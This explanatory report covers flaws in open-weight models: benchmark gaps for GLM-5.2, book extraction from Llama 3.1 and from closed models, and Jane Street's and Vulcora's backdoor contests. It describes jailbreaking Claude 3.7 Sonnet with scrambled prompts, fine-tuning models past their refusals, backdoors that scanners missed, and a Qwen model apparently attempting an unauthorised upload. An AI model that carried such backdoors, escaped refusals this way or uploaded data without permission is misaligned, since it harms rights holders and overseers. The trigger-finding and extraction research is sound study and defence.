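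The stronger evidence against Z.ai's claim is the comparison with Opus 4.6, which is older than either model Z.ai named. GLM-5.2 was only about four points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test, a gap that could be partly chance, but 18 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had qualified its claim with the words "under similar token consumption", but CAISI gave every model the same token budget on each test, so the qualification doesn't obviously explain the difference.

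It is less clear why GLM-5.2 did so much worse on the private test. Contamination is one possibility. Another is that PortBench requires longer and less familiar work than fixing a single reported problem. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored almost the same as GLM-5.2 on both tests, so the gap isn't limited to Chinese or open-weight models. Opus 4.8 gained eight points over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench but about one on PortBench, which suggests that improvements on a public test don't reliably carry over to a private one.

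CAISI also warns that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' because it uses different instructions, software and token limits. Z.ai could therefore have reported a higher score honestly, and a developer's figure for its own model isn't directly comparable with CAISI's figure for a rival.

An institute's figures for the same model can change between assessments. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave it 21.4% on ExploitBench, a set of Chrome exploit tasks that gives credit for partial attacks. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July, they put GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, Kimi K3 at 32.2% and the leading American models at 76.2%. The three-point difference for GLM-5.2 is small compared with the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models, but it is larger than the 0.9-point margin CAISI had given.

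The commentator Zvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's launch scores had a further advantage because Moonshot reported all of them at maximum effort, a setting that typically uses many more tokens than comparable tests of the best American models. He expected Kimi K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, but he was writing before the weights were released, when few people had been able to try it.

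Keeping PortBench secret protects it from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether its tasks are fair or its marking is sound. In May CAISI said it would publish a detailed description. Outsiders can already test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by writing new programming tasks, keeping them off the internet and running both models on their own machines, where neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek will see the questions.

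## Memorised books in Llama 3.1

A model that has memorised a novel may contain an illegal copy of it, and authors and publishers have sued AI companies over that possibility. The plaintiffs tend to describe language models as giant copying machines, while the companies reply that a model learns only statistical patterns. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" (Tishler, 2026, *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*).

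Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In May 2025, computer scientists and lawyers from Stanford, Cornell and West Virginia University published *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which tested both claims one book at a time. They have since expanded the study to 200 books and 14 models.

### Calculating a chance without generating text

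The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. For each book, a program takes a passage of 100 tokens, uses the first 50 as a prompt, and calculates how likely the model is to continue with exactly the next 50. It then moves ten characters along and repeats this. *The Great Gatsby*, at 270,870 characters, gives about 27,000 passages. The passages overlap because outsiders don't know how Meta divided the books for training, and a passage that starts in the wrong place might fail to reveal text the model has memorised.

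The program feeds the model the whole passage and looks up the probability it gives to each token that comes next in the book. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the model would reproduce the text, so the model doesn't have to write anything during the test.

One of the study's examples is a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about the "careless people" Tom and Daisy. The prompt stops at the word "retreated", and the book goes on "back into their money". Suppose that each of these four words is one token and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. (These four numbers are invented.) The chance that it writes all four is:

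0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89

The rest of the sentence brings the total to 32 tokens. For the 30-billion-weight version of Llama 1, the actual product of the token probabilities was 35.2%, so someone who entered the same prompt repeatedly would get Fitzgerald's exact ending about once in three attempts. A product of 35.2% over 32 tokens requires an average probability of nearly 97% per token. At 90% per token the chance would be 3.4%, and at 50% it would be one in four billion.

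The main tests use 50-token passages, which are harder still to reproduce. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it, or one in 1,000 attempts. That requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Some passages would take more than 10 quadrillion attempts to reproduce, according to Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book*.

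A model might also give a passage a high probability by predicting text well, so the team tested models on books they couldn't have memorised. Microsoft did not train Phi-4 on whole copyrighted books, and in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* the team found only four small areas extractable from it, all containing widely copied quotations such as verses from the King James Bible. The team also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting their training data. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotes had a probability less than a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

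With these controls, a long exact match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, much stronger than the evidence Finke drew from the short embeddings in gpt-oss. It doesn't prove that the text came from Books3, since the training data may have included it from another source.

### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

Cooper and colleagues calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one continuation that the model has more than a given chance of generating. The table gives coverage for J.K. Rowling's first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta.

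| Model | Book | Chance of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

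The 43.26% figure updates the 42% that made headlines in 2025, when the study covered 36 books. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of Harry Potter in Llama 3.1 70B is about 96%. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and one of the study's lead authors, told Understanding AI that the team had expected about 1 or 2%.

Llama 3.1 70B also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. But most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, even at the lowest threshold, and the model could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. The companies' description of memorisation as a rare fault is therefore accurate for the average book but badly wrong for a few famous ones. The sample can't be used to estimate how many such books there are, because the team picked half of the 200 by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

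Coverage varied widely between models of similar size. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, it was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in an early DeepSeek model. Within Meta's series, newer models generally memorised more than older ones of the same size. Coverage also depended on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prompt to nearly 80% with an 800-token prompt. A low figure may therefore mean only that the prompt was too short to extract the text.

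Nobody outside Meta knows why Llama 3.1 memorised so much. Understanding AI points out that Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Llama 1 65B, and may have used Books3 several times to reach that total. Fan sites and reviews that quote the books could also have contributed. Lemley doubts that quotation is the main cause, because people quote the same few lines and the memorised passages come from throughout the book. One reader suggested that the source could be fan fiction that reprints the original text with characters commenting on it, which would include more than the popular quotations.

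### A whole book from its opening words

The team tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could write out a whole book, not just continue separate passages. They gave it the start of Harry Potter's first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it write 50 tokens at a time, feeding its output back in as the next prompt. They used beam search, a method with no random choices that follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program replaced its stop signal with the next chapter heading.

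The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. The code was about 100 lines long. The method involves no randomness, so other people can repeat it.

Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, and it is weak evidence of what people normally get from Llama. They tested base models, whereas most people use chat versions. Extracting a book passage by passage would require supplying half of it as prompts, and a reader without the other half couldn't tell a correct continuation from an invented one. The researchers think people are unlikely to bother, because it is much easier to pirate a book in other ways. They didn't measure how often ordinary users receive memorised text.

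In other respects the study probably understates the problem. It counts only exact matches, so a continuation with one changed word is missed. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found significantly more extraction when they included near matches (*How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, 2026). They also found that, on its first attempt, beam search can often produce a nearly exact version of a passage that random sampling would produce only 0.1% of the time, so the figure of 1,000 attempts can exaggerate the difficulty. A model with millions of users also gets many attempts. If a million people entered the same prompt, about 1,000 of them would, on average, see a passage with a 0.1% chance of appearing.

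### The same books in closed models

The calculation requires the probability of one particular token at every step, however unlikely that token is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have increasingly restricted access to these probabilities, according to Understanding AI. The team also needed base models and control over how tokens were chosen. With the weights on their own machines, the researchers ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took 394 days of processor time.

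Some of the same researchers then tested closed models, using only prompts and replies. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models to continue a book's opening word for word, and if the reply was close enough they kept asking for more. They ran these tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, so they were using findings from an open-weight model to decide what to look for in models they couldn't inspect, as researchers had done with the anomalous tokens in GPT-3.

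Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak, and the team recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied after 258 attempts with scrambled versions of the instruction, and the team recovered 95.8%. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and refused to continue after the first chapter, so the team recovered 4.0%. These percentages count long, nearly exact stretches of text, so they aren't comparable with the 43.26% for Llama, which is calculated from the probabilities of exact 50-token matches.

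All four models failed at the first step on the control, a novel published in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word from leading AI models*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less of the book tested. These low figures are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 may have memorised little of Harry Potter, or it may have memorised all of it and been better at refusing. With Llama's weights, researchers could measure memorisation whether or not the model would refuse to reproduce the text.

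Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, though the researchers don't say why. On 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

In March 2026 Xinyue Liu and colleagues reported a way round refusals in the preprint *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, as a commercial writing assistant might. Tishler reports that the trained models then reproduced up to 85 to 90% of books that were not in that training data, although the same prompts had produced almost no exact text before. Training GPT-4o only on Haruki Murakami's novels led it to reproduce books by dozens of unrelated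 authors. Training on synthetic stories produced almost no long exact passages, according to IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies* (2026). The books must already have been in the weights, and post-training had only made the models less likely to reproduce them. OpenAI has argued in court that its safety training prevents this kind of output.

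### What the finding means in court

Copyright holders can object to the copying a company does to train a model, the copy that may exist inside the model, and the copies it outputs. The Llama study is directly relevant to the last two but does not address the first.

American courts have so far dealt mainly with training. In June 2025, about a month after the study first appeared, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against a group of writers that included Kadrey. He found that they hadn't produced enough evidence of harm to their market, and stressed that the decision was narrow, according to Nation Thailand's *Five publishers sue Meta over Llama training data*. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in this case and a similar one against Anthropic both remarked on the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. The study suggests that Kadrey would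 have had trouble finding such evidence for *Sandman Slim*.

No American court has yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a book it has memorised, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. In Europe, a Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The Munich ruling was under appeal at the start of 2026. Lemley and Cooper expect American judges to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B could well contain a copy of Harry Potter but almost certainly wouldn't contain one of *Sandman Slim*.

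That difference would help Meta against class actions, in which one case covers many authors whose claims must be broadly alike. Few authors can afford to sue alone. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation claims don't suit class actions, because somebody would have to test each book in each model.

On 5 May 2026 five publishers, including Macmillan and Hachette, and the novelist Scott Turow filed a proposed class action against Meta. They allege that Llama, given two sentences from James Stewart's textbook *Calculus: Early Transcendentals*, continues the text word for word, according to Punto Informatico's *Case editrici fanno causa a Meta*. One example doesn't show how often this happens. A Meta spokesman said that courts have rightly found that training on copyrighted material can be fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He said the company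 would fight the suit aggressively. Meta hadn't replied to questions about the study itself when Understanding AI published its article.

Lemley represented Meta in Kadrey's case until January 2025, when he dropped the company as a client. Cooper worked for Microsoft, the maker of Phi-4, until December 2025. Both disclosed these ties. The study's worst result concerns Meta, and anyone who suspects favouritism can rerun the tests because the code is public.

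American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and a court can order infringing copies destroyed, though nobody could enforce such an order on every downloaded copy of Llama. The risk is greater for developers who publish their weights. If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of Harry Potter, every download distributes another one. The developer of a closed model can filter the model's output and make it hard for outsiders to prove that the book is there. Lemley called this difference "kind of perverse". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell who has worked with several of the researchers, thinks judges might instead go easier on Meta, because they could see publishing weights as a public service.

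## Jane Street's backdoored models and who could find the triggers

People who look for a backdoor and the trigger that activates it usually have nothing to check their results against, unlike the team that tested Llama 3.1 for memorised books, which had the books. If they find nothing, the model may be clean or they may have missed something. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set up a contest that removed this uncertainty. It trained backdoors into four language models, published the weights and invited the public to find triggers it already knew.

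Jane Street made a small warm-up model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion weights. It made the other three, numbered 1 to 3, from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. It didn't name the originals, but contestants identified them from the configuration files and by comparing weights. Each large model takes up about 600 gigabytes, more than most people can run, so Jane Street also provided an interface that returned replies and activations. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant says the interface was slow and had a daily quota. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a team of two friends, says the training "apparently" took 20,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one data-centre chip running for more than two years.

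Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 100 people had entered. Another contestant summarised the firm's account of the results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
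| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody in full |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody in full |

The success rate among everyone who tried was probably lower than these figures suggest, because people who found nothing had little reason to submit an entry.

### The warm-up model

Contestants could run the warm-up model on their own machines, and some found its hidden behaviour before its trigger. The contestant in *Looking for backdoors* subtracted the weights of the original Qwen model from those of the warm-up model, which left only Jane Street's changes. The next step was to exaggerate those changes:

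*W*(α) = *W*(original) + α × (*W*(warm-up) − *W*(original))

An α of 0 gives the original model, and an α of 1 gives the warm-up model. Values above 1 go past the warm-up model and can make the planted behaviour appear without its trigger. At an α of about 5, the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio in words ("one point six one eight zero three" and so on). Lower values gave less consistent results, and at 10 the model wrote gibberish.

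The two friends found the golden ratio the same way and confirmed it with a method that uses only output probabilities. At each step, their program compared the next-token probabilities of the warm-up model and the original, and followed the tokens whose probability had risen most in the warm-up model. To work backwards to the trigger, they used a program that started with random tokens and repeatedly swapped them for others that made the golden ratio more likely. The sequences it settled on kept including "pi", often with words such as "digit".

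Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than it had intended and often fired when someone merely mentioned pi. This made the behaviour easier to find but the exact trigger harder to identify. The contestant in *Looking for backdoors* found so many working prompts, including a nonsensical request for "the first 31415 digits banana", that they doubted for some time whether they had found the right trigger.

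### How one contestant found the Game of Life

The same contestant spent about a month studying the large models through the interface, using only prompts and activations, without making progress. On the last day they turned to the weights. Running an exaggerated version of a 671-billion-weight model would have cost too much, but they could subtract one set of weights from another without running the model.

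The subtraction showed that Jane Street had changed only three kinds of weight matrix, all in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. One of these matrices has 1,536 rows and 7,168 columns, so its changes amount to about 11 million numbers in every layer. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites such a grid as a sum of simple patterns, with the strongest first:

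Δ*W* = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

When the layer receives an input *x*, the first pattern, which has strength *s*₁, changes the output by *s*₁(*v*₁ · *x*)*u*₁. The product *v*₁ · *x* is large if the input points in the same direction as *v*₁ and close to zero if the two are unrelated, so *v*₁ describes the kind of input that the change responds to most. The two friends used the same technique and found that the first pattern alone accounted for 60 to 83% of the total variation in these matrices.

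In a model's early layers, the input still resembles the embeddings of the tokens the user typed. A program can therefore score every token in the vocabulary by how closely its embedding aligns with *v*₁ and list the highest-scoring ones. Doing this for every layer produces too many lists to read, so the contestant looked for layers whose main directions resembled one another. In Model 1, layers 3, 4 and 5 stood out, and tokens containing "O" or ".O" ranked high in all three.

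The contestant gave Google's Gemini lists of tokens and Model 1's replies to prompts built from them. After a few rounds Gemini produced a strong hypothesis, the Game of Life, which is a simulation on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. When the prompt was a board of three lines, ".O.", "OOO" and "...", Model 1 listed the number of live neighbours and the new state for each of the nine cells in turn, then wrote out the next board correctly.

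Model 2 described the same three lines as a diamond-like shape. Model 1 also lost the behaviour when the prompt began with "Solve this:" or used X in place of O. There are only 512 possible three-by-three boards, so all of them could have been tested quickly, but the hard part was thinking to try them.

### What the comparison depends on

The method needs a clean original to subtract. The contestant thinks the trigger's tokens might also show up in the backdoored weights alone, but would be harder to pick out from the model's ordinary structure. The method also works better when the trigger consists of a few distinctive tokens, because a trigger that depended on the meaning of a whole sentence might leave no list of tokens to find.

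Even with the original model and the right technique, researchers still have to interpret the output. Kruger and the two friends also applied SVD to the changes in Model 1. The friends looked mainly at later layers and noticed a clean energy theme in tokens such as "Renewable" and "atmospheric". Kruger's results contained many "." and "O" tokens, but he dismissed them as noise because they are common, and pursued "October" instead. He later wrote that the signal was in the data he had filtered out. The successful contestant also showed similar tokens to Claude and ChatGPT, but neither identified the pattern that Gemini had.

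According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this kind of weight analysis was one of three winning approaches. He now thinks that exaggerating the changes would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. That is doubtful, because the two friends exaggerated the changes in the large models on a rented server. When they amplified all the changed matrices at once, they mostly got encyclopaedia-like text in several languages. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for backdoors. The friends also tried its approach on the warm-up model, but it produced no useful candidates.

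Neither the friends' random prompting nor the month of work with activations found a large model's trigger. These are only two accounts, but they support the view that access to weights matters for finding backdoors, and they show that access may not be enough.

### Convincing answers that were wrong

On 23 March, seven weeks before the results, Kruger posted a write-up claiming to have solved all four models. He had spent six weeks on the problem, logged more than 5,000 test results, rented powerful chips by the hour and consulted a panel of five AI models. His main test was to ask the large models to say "I hate you" 100 times, which they normally refused to do. He took the test from a 2024 Anthropic paper on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only under certain conditions. Model 1 complied if its system prompt gave the date as October 2025. Model 2 complied if the prompt identified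 it as "Edward Earth", and Model 3 if it was identified as "The Dormant One".

Kruger also found that Model 1 didn't respond to other months of 2025 or to October in other years. Another contestant congratulated him on having "completely solved the challenge".

All of Kruger's answers were wrong, and he said so in the same thread on the day the results came out. He now thinks the models were going along with whatever role the prompt suggested. His controls had shown that the effect depended on particular words, but ordinary models can also be sensitive to particular words. He needed to try the same prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3 to find out whether Jane Street had planted the effect. He did compare the models with the original on another behaviour, writing code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and the original did it too.

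He had also read the organisers' personal websites for clues, and one organiser's interest in the sleeper agents paper helped persuade him, wrongly, that the trigger was a date.

The contestant in *My attempt* found something that looked even more like sabotage when they asked Model 1 to write a function that checks a user's password. Without a system prompt, the model wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which are scrambled versions that are safer to store. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", the code compared the passwords as plain text. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 didn't. Removing the colon or moving the sentence into the user's message also restored the safer code. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, posted before the results, the contestant called this a "backdoor-like trigger family".

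However, a system prompt of just "Hello." also produced plain-text passwords, and the official trigger had nothing to do with dates. CrowdStrike had found that R1 wrote less secure code when certain phrases were in the system prompt. The password example suggests that such shifts can be quite large on a single task even when nobody planned them, although Jane Street's training may have made Model 1 more erratic than the original.

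The two friends had better controls and still got Model 1 wrong. They found that Model 3 could fall into endless repetition, sometimes of "REF", and three different methods pointed to that token. For Models 1 and 2, they settled on repetition of "ODE" and "Secret" respectively. Their search program found inputs that produced each repetition in the matching model. It couldn't find equally good inputs when they swapped the targets between models, or reliable ones for the original DeepSeek-V3. These controls show that the three models differed from the original and from one another, but any extra training could cause such differences. For Model 1 at least, the repetition wasn't the planted behaviour. The friends had said they weren't sure.

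These contestants may have noticed part of Model 3's backdoor, since Jane Street says only that nobody fully identified it. Other contestants also saw Model 3 repeat itself or switch to German without warning, and Jane Street listed the German text among the false positives. It also listed jailbreaks and the "hello claude" prompt, which leads DeepSeek's models to identify themselves as Anthropic's Claude. Both produce odd behaviour in models nobody has tampered with.

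*Dormant Behavior Audit*, a published set of tests, uses an "Alibaba Cloud backdoor" in Models 2 and 3 as its main example. It reports rates of 34.1% for the best triggers in Model 2 and 13.5% to 22.0% in Model 3, with no false positives in 490 comparison cases. Jane Street's reported results don't support this finding, but the firm hasn't disclosed the triggers for those two models, so outsiders can't check it directly.

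### Vulcora's seven models

Vulcora, a security company, ran a second contest in July 2026. It made seven models from SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, which has 135 million weights and can run on a laptop. According to *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, one was a teaching model whose backdoor appeared when a user entered a published prompt, five were decoys and one had an undisclosed trigger. Before the launch, Vulcora published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, a code that entrants could later use to check that the company hadn't changed it, whereas Jane Street's entrants had to trust the organisers.

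In *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, a user called ArianVR advertised a prize of $51,200 and promised the answer on 21 July. The prize doubled every day, so $51,200 was presumably its final value. The announcement claimed that every open-source backdoor scanner Vulcora had tried passed all seven models as clean, and that several rated a clean model more suspicious than the backdoored one. After the answer came out, Vulcora published an article whose headline called the backdoored model the "least" suspicious of the seven.

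Vulcora has a commercial reason to publicise this result. It offers a product, Protora, which it describes with the words "detect", "attest" and "excise", and the contest suggests that free tools can't do the job. The company built the models and chose which scanners to try, so it could have designed a backdoor that those scanners were bound to miss. The result is fair evidence that such a backdoor can exist, even in a tiny model, but weak evidence of how often scanners fail. Identifying which model has a backdoor is easier than recovering its trigger. A random guess among the six models other than the teaching one would be right one time in six.

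### How far a puzzle resembles a released model

Jane Street's contestants knew that each model had a backdoor, and some spent nearly all their spare time for weeks looking for it. People who download a new model have other uses for it, so their numbers help only if they are likely to type the trigger. Somebody would probably have stumbled on the warm-up model's backdoor, because people ask about pi and prompts similar to the trigger also set it off. Model 1's trigger was much narrower. A person who pasted in a Game of Life board would normally add a question, and in the published examples even two extra words stopped the behaviour.

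Jane Street's entrants could also subtract the weights of a clean original, so the contest closely resembles an attack in which somebody tampers with a well-known model and uploads the altered copy. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of altered copies. A suspicious user could compare such a copy with the model it came from, although rounding changes almost every weight a little and legitimate further training can change many of them a lot. The comparison is much less useful when a developer plants a backdoor in its own model, because the developer doesn't have to publish a clean version. Even if it publishes a base version, the backdoor may be buried among the other changes from post-training or already present in the base.

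The planted behaviours were also unusually easy to recognise, because chat models don't normally recite the golden ratio or calculate a Game of Life board unprompted. The plain-text password check was an accident in the contest, but an attacker would be more likely to choose something like it, since a reviewer could put it down to the model's uneven coding.

In other ways the contest was probably harder than a well-funded investigation would be. Jane Street uses puzzles partly for hiring. *can you reverse engineer our neural network* says that anyone who solved an earlier puzzle had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm, and that Jane Street had designed that puzzle's network to defeat standard brute-force methods. Most entrants had limited money and hardware. The interface for Model 3 also broke down, and one contestant's requests repeatedly stalled without producing any text. Nobody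 solved Models 2 and 3 under these conditions, but they may still be solvable. The contestant who found the Game of Life still thinks both are.

Kruger learned that he was wrong because Jane Street published the answers. Outside a contest, a mistaken claim of a backdoor can go uncorrected indefinitely. The debate over Qwen3.8's attempted upload to Beijing can't be settled in the same way, because only Alibaba could know whether it planted the behaviour, and sceptics would have little reason to accept a denial.

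## How soon each flaw was found, and why

Jane Street's contestants had a deadline and knew there was something to find. People who download an ordinary release have neither advantage, and they have taken from two days to four years to report a flaw. The table covers eight flaws in models from five developers. A measurement counts as systematic if somebody tested a whole set of prompts, tokens or books instead of giving a few examples.

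| Flaw | Model released | First public report | First systematic measurement | Time to first report | Found by | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick: gap between announced and published model | 5 Apr 2025 | 7 Apr 2025 | 12 Apr 2025 | 2 days at most | People who downloaded it | Prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1: anomalous tokens | 20 Jan 2025 | 25 Jan 2025 | 25 Jan 2025 | 5 days | A hobbyist | Prompts and the published vocabulary |
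| DeepSeek-R1: political refusals | 20 Jan 2025 | 28 Jan 2025 | 28 Jan 2025 | 8 days at most | A security firm | Prompts to a hosted copy |
| GLM-5.2: help with exploits | 16 Jun 2026 | 17 Jul 2026 | 17 Jul 2026 | 31 days | A US government institute | Weights on its own servers |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: attempted upload | By 26 Aug 2026 | 26 Oct 2026 | Rough rate only | At least 2 months | A rival developer | An agent environment that records commands |
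| Llama 3.1: memorised books | Jul 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 | About 10 months | University researchers | Token probabilities from the weights |
| DeepSeek-R1: insecure code | 20 Jan 2025 | 20 Nov 2025 | 20 Nov 2025 | 10 months | A security firm | 30,250 prompts to the full model |
| GPT-2: anomalous tokens | Feb 2019 | Feb 2023 | 2024 | About 4 years | Two independent researchers | Embeddings, then prompts |

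Several of these flaws may have been found earlier than the dates given here. The Decoder described testers' complaints about Llama 4 on 7 April, so somebody had probably noticed the gap a day earlier. CrowdStrike cites a Guardian article on Tiananmen and Taiwan as an example of early work on R1. That article is dated 28 January, the same day as Promptfoo's count, and users may well have posted examples before either.

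CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and published it on 17 July, 31 days after the release. Sivesind (2026), in *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*, puts the release three days earlier, on 13 June, and reports that outside tests appeared within days. Those tests measured how well the model found software flaws, not whether it would refuse to exploit them.

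The four-year interval for GPT-2 starts in February 2019, when OpenAI published the smallest version. Starting it in November 2019, when OpenAI published the largest, would shorten it to about three years and three months.

All the intervals also include the time people spent checking and writing up their work. A hobbyist can post a result the same evening, while a university team may need months. CrowdStrike doesn't say when it ran its tests, but it compared R1 with a later Western reasoning model of 120 billion weights, most likely gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If so, at least some of the testing happened more than six months after R1's release, so slow publication explains only part of the delay.

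### Why some flaws took days and others took years

The clearest difference between the flaws found quickly and those found slowly is whether an ordinary prompt reveals them. Anyone who chatted with the published Maverick could see that it wrote differently from the model on LMArena, and anyone who asked R1 about Tiananmen got a canned reply. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, so its weakness showed up only in long exploit-writing tasks. R1's insecure code showed up only as a higher rate of bad programs across hundreds of answers.

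R1 is a good test of this explanation because the table includes both a quick discovery and a slow one for it. Researchers found its refusals in eight days but took ten months to find its insecure code, even though both involved the same weights and many of the same subjects, such as Tibet and Falun Gong. The model's size, the cost of a single prompt and the developer's fame were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

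Prior suspicion doesn't explain the timing well either. It helps most when it points to a particular symptom as well as a subject. CrowdStrike writes that R1's political biases were fairly "easy to anticipate", and testers were asking it political questions from the first week, but nobody published a test of how the same subjects affected its code until November. Writers who sued Meta suspected memorisation in 2023, before Llama 3.1 existed, but the first book-by-book measurement of that model came ten months after its release.

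GPT-2's tokens don't fit the first explanation well. A single prompt containing " SolidGoldMagikarp" is enough to make some models misbehave, but hardly anyone had a reason to type it, and people lacked a method for picking a few dozen bad tokens out of 50,257. After Rumbelow and Watkins described one, a hobbyist found similar tokens in DeepSeek's models within five days of R1's release. R1 was much more famous in its first week than GPT-2 ever was, and DeepSeek-V3, which the hobbyist also tested, had been public for a month. Even so, fame alone is unlikely to explain why the time to discovery fell from four years to a month or less.

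Existing software helped in the same way with R1's refusals. Webster needed only a short settings file to send more than 1,000 prompts to R1 and count the refusals. Cooper and colleagues also relied on a simple calculation, but they had to build the system that applied it to whole books.

The cost of running a model only partly explains how soon its flaw was found. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights and runs on a laptop, yet its flaw took the longest to find. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Sivesind. In the 8-bit version that CAISI used, the weights alone take up about 744 gigabytes, too much to fit on five of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. CAISI could pay for such hardware, but a hobbyist usually can't.

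Hosting companies have removed much of this barrier for anyone who only needs to send prompts. Webster, for example, never ran R1 himself. Sending many prompts is still expensive, though. CrowdStrike sent R1 about 22 times as many prompts as Webster did and needed another model to grade every answer, while Webster only had to check for a missing reasoning trace. Hosted copies are also often little use to researchers who need embeddings, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with GPT-2, or the probability of every token in a book, as Cooper and colleagues did with Llama 3.1.

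Eight cases are too few to measure how much each cause contributes, and the causes overlap. For example, a flaw that any user can see is also cheap to test for and easy to suspect. But the cost of testing seems to affect who can find a flaw more than how soon someone finds it.

### Flaws that have no date yet

The table can include only flaws that somebody has found, which makes public scrutiny look faster than it is. At the end of January 2025, it would have listed two flaws for R1, its anomalous tokens and its refusals, which took an average of six and a half days to find. In November, CrowdStrike published a third, which had been in R1 all along, and the average rose to about 106 days.

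Statisticians call this problem right truncation, and it is worst for new models. A flaw in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that takes ten months to find can't appear in any table before June 2027. Comparing the known flaws of a model released last month with those of a model released three years ago would make it look as if discovery had become much faster, even if nothing had changed. Some flaws may never get a discovery date. Nobody has publicly identified the triggers of Jane Street's Models 2 and 3, and outsiders know about those backdoors only because the firm said they exist.

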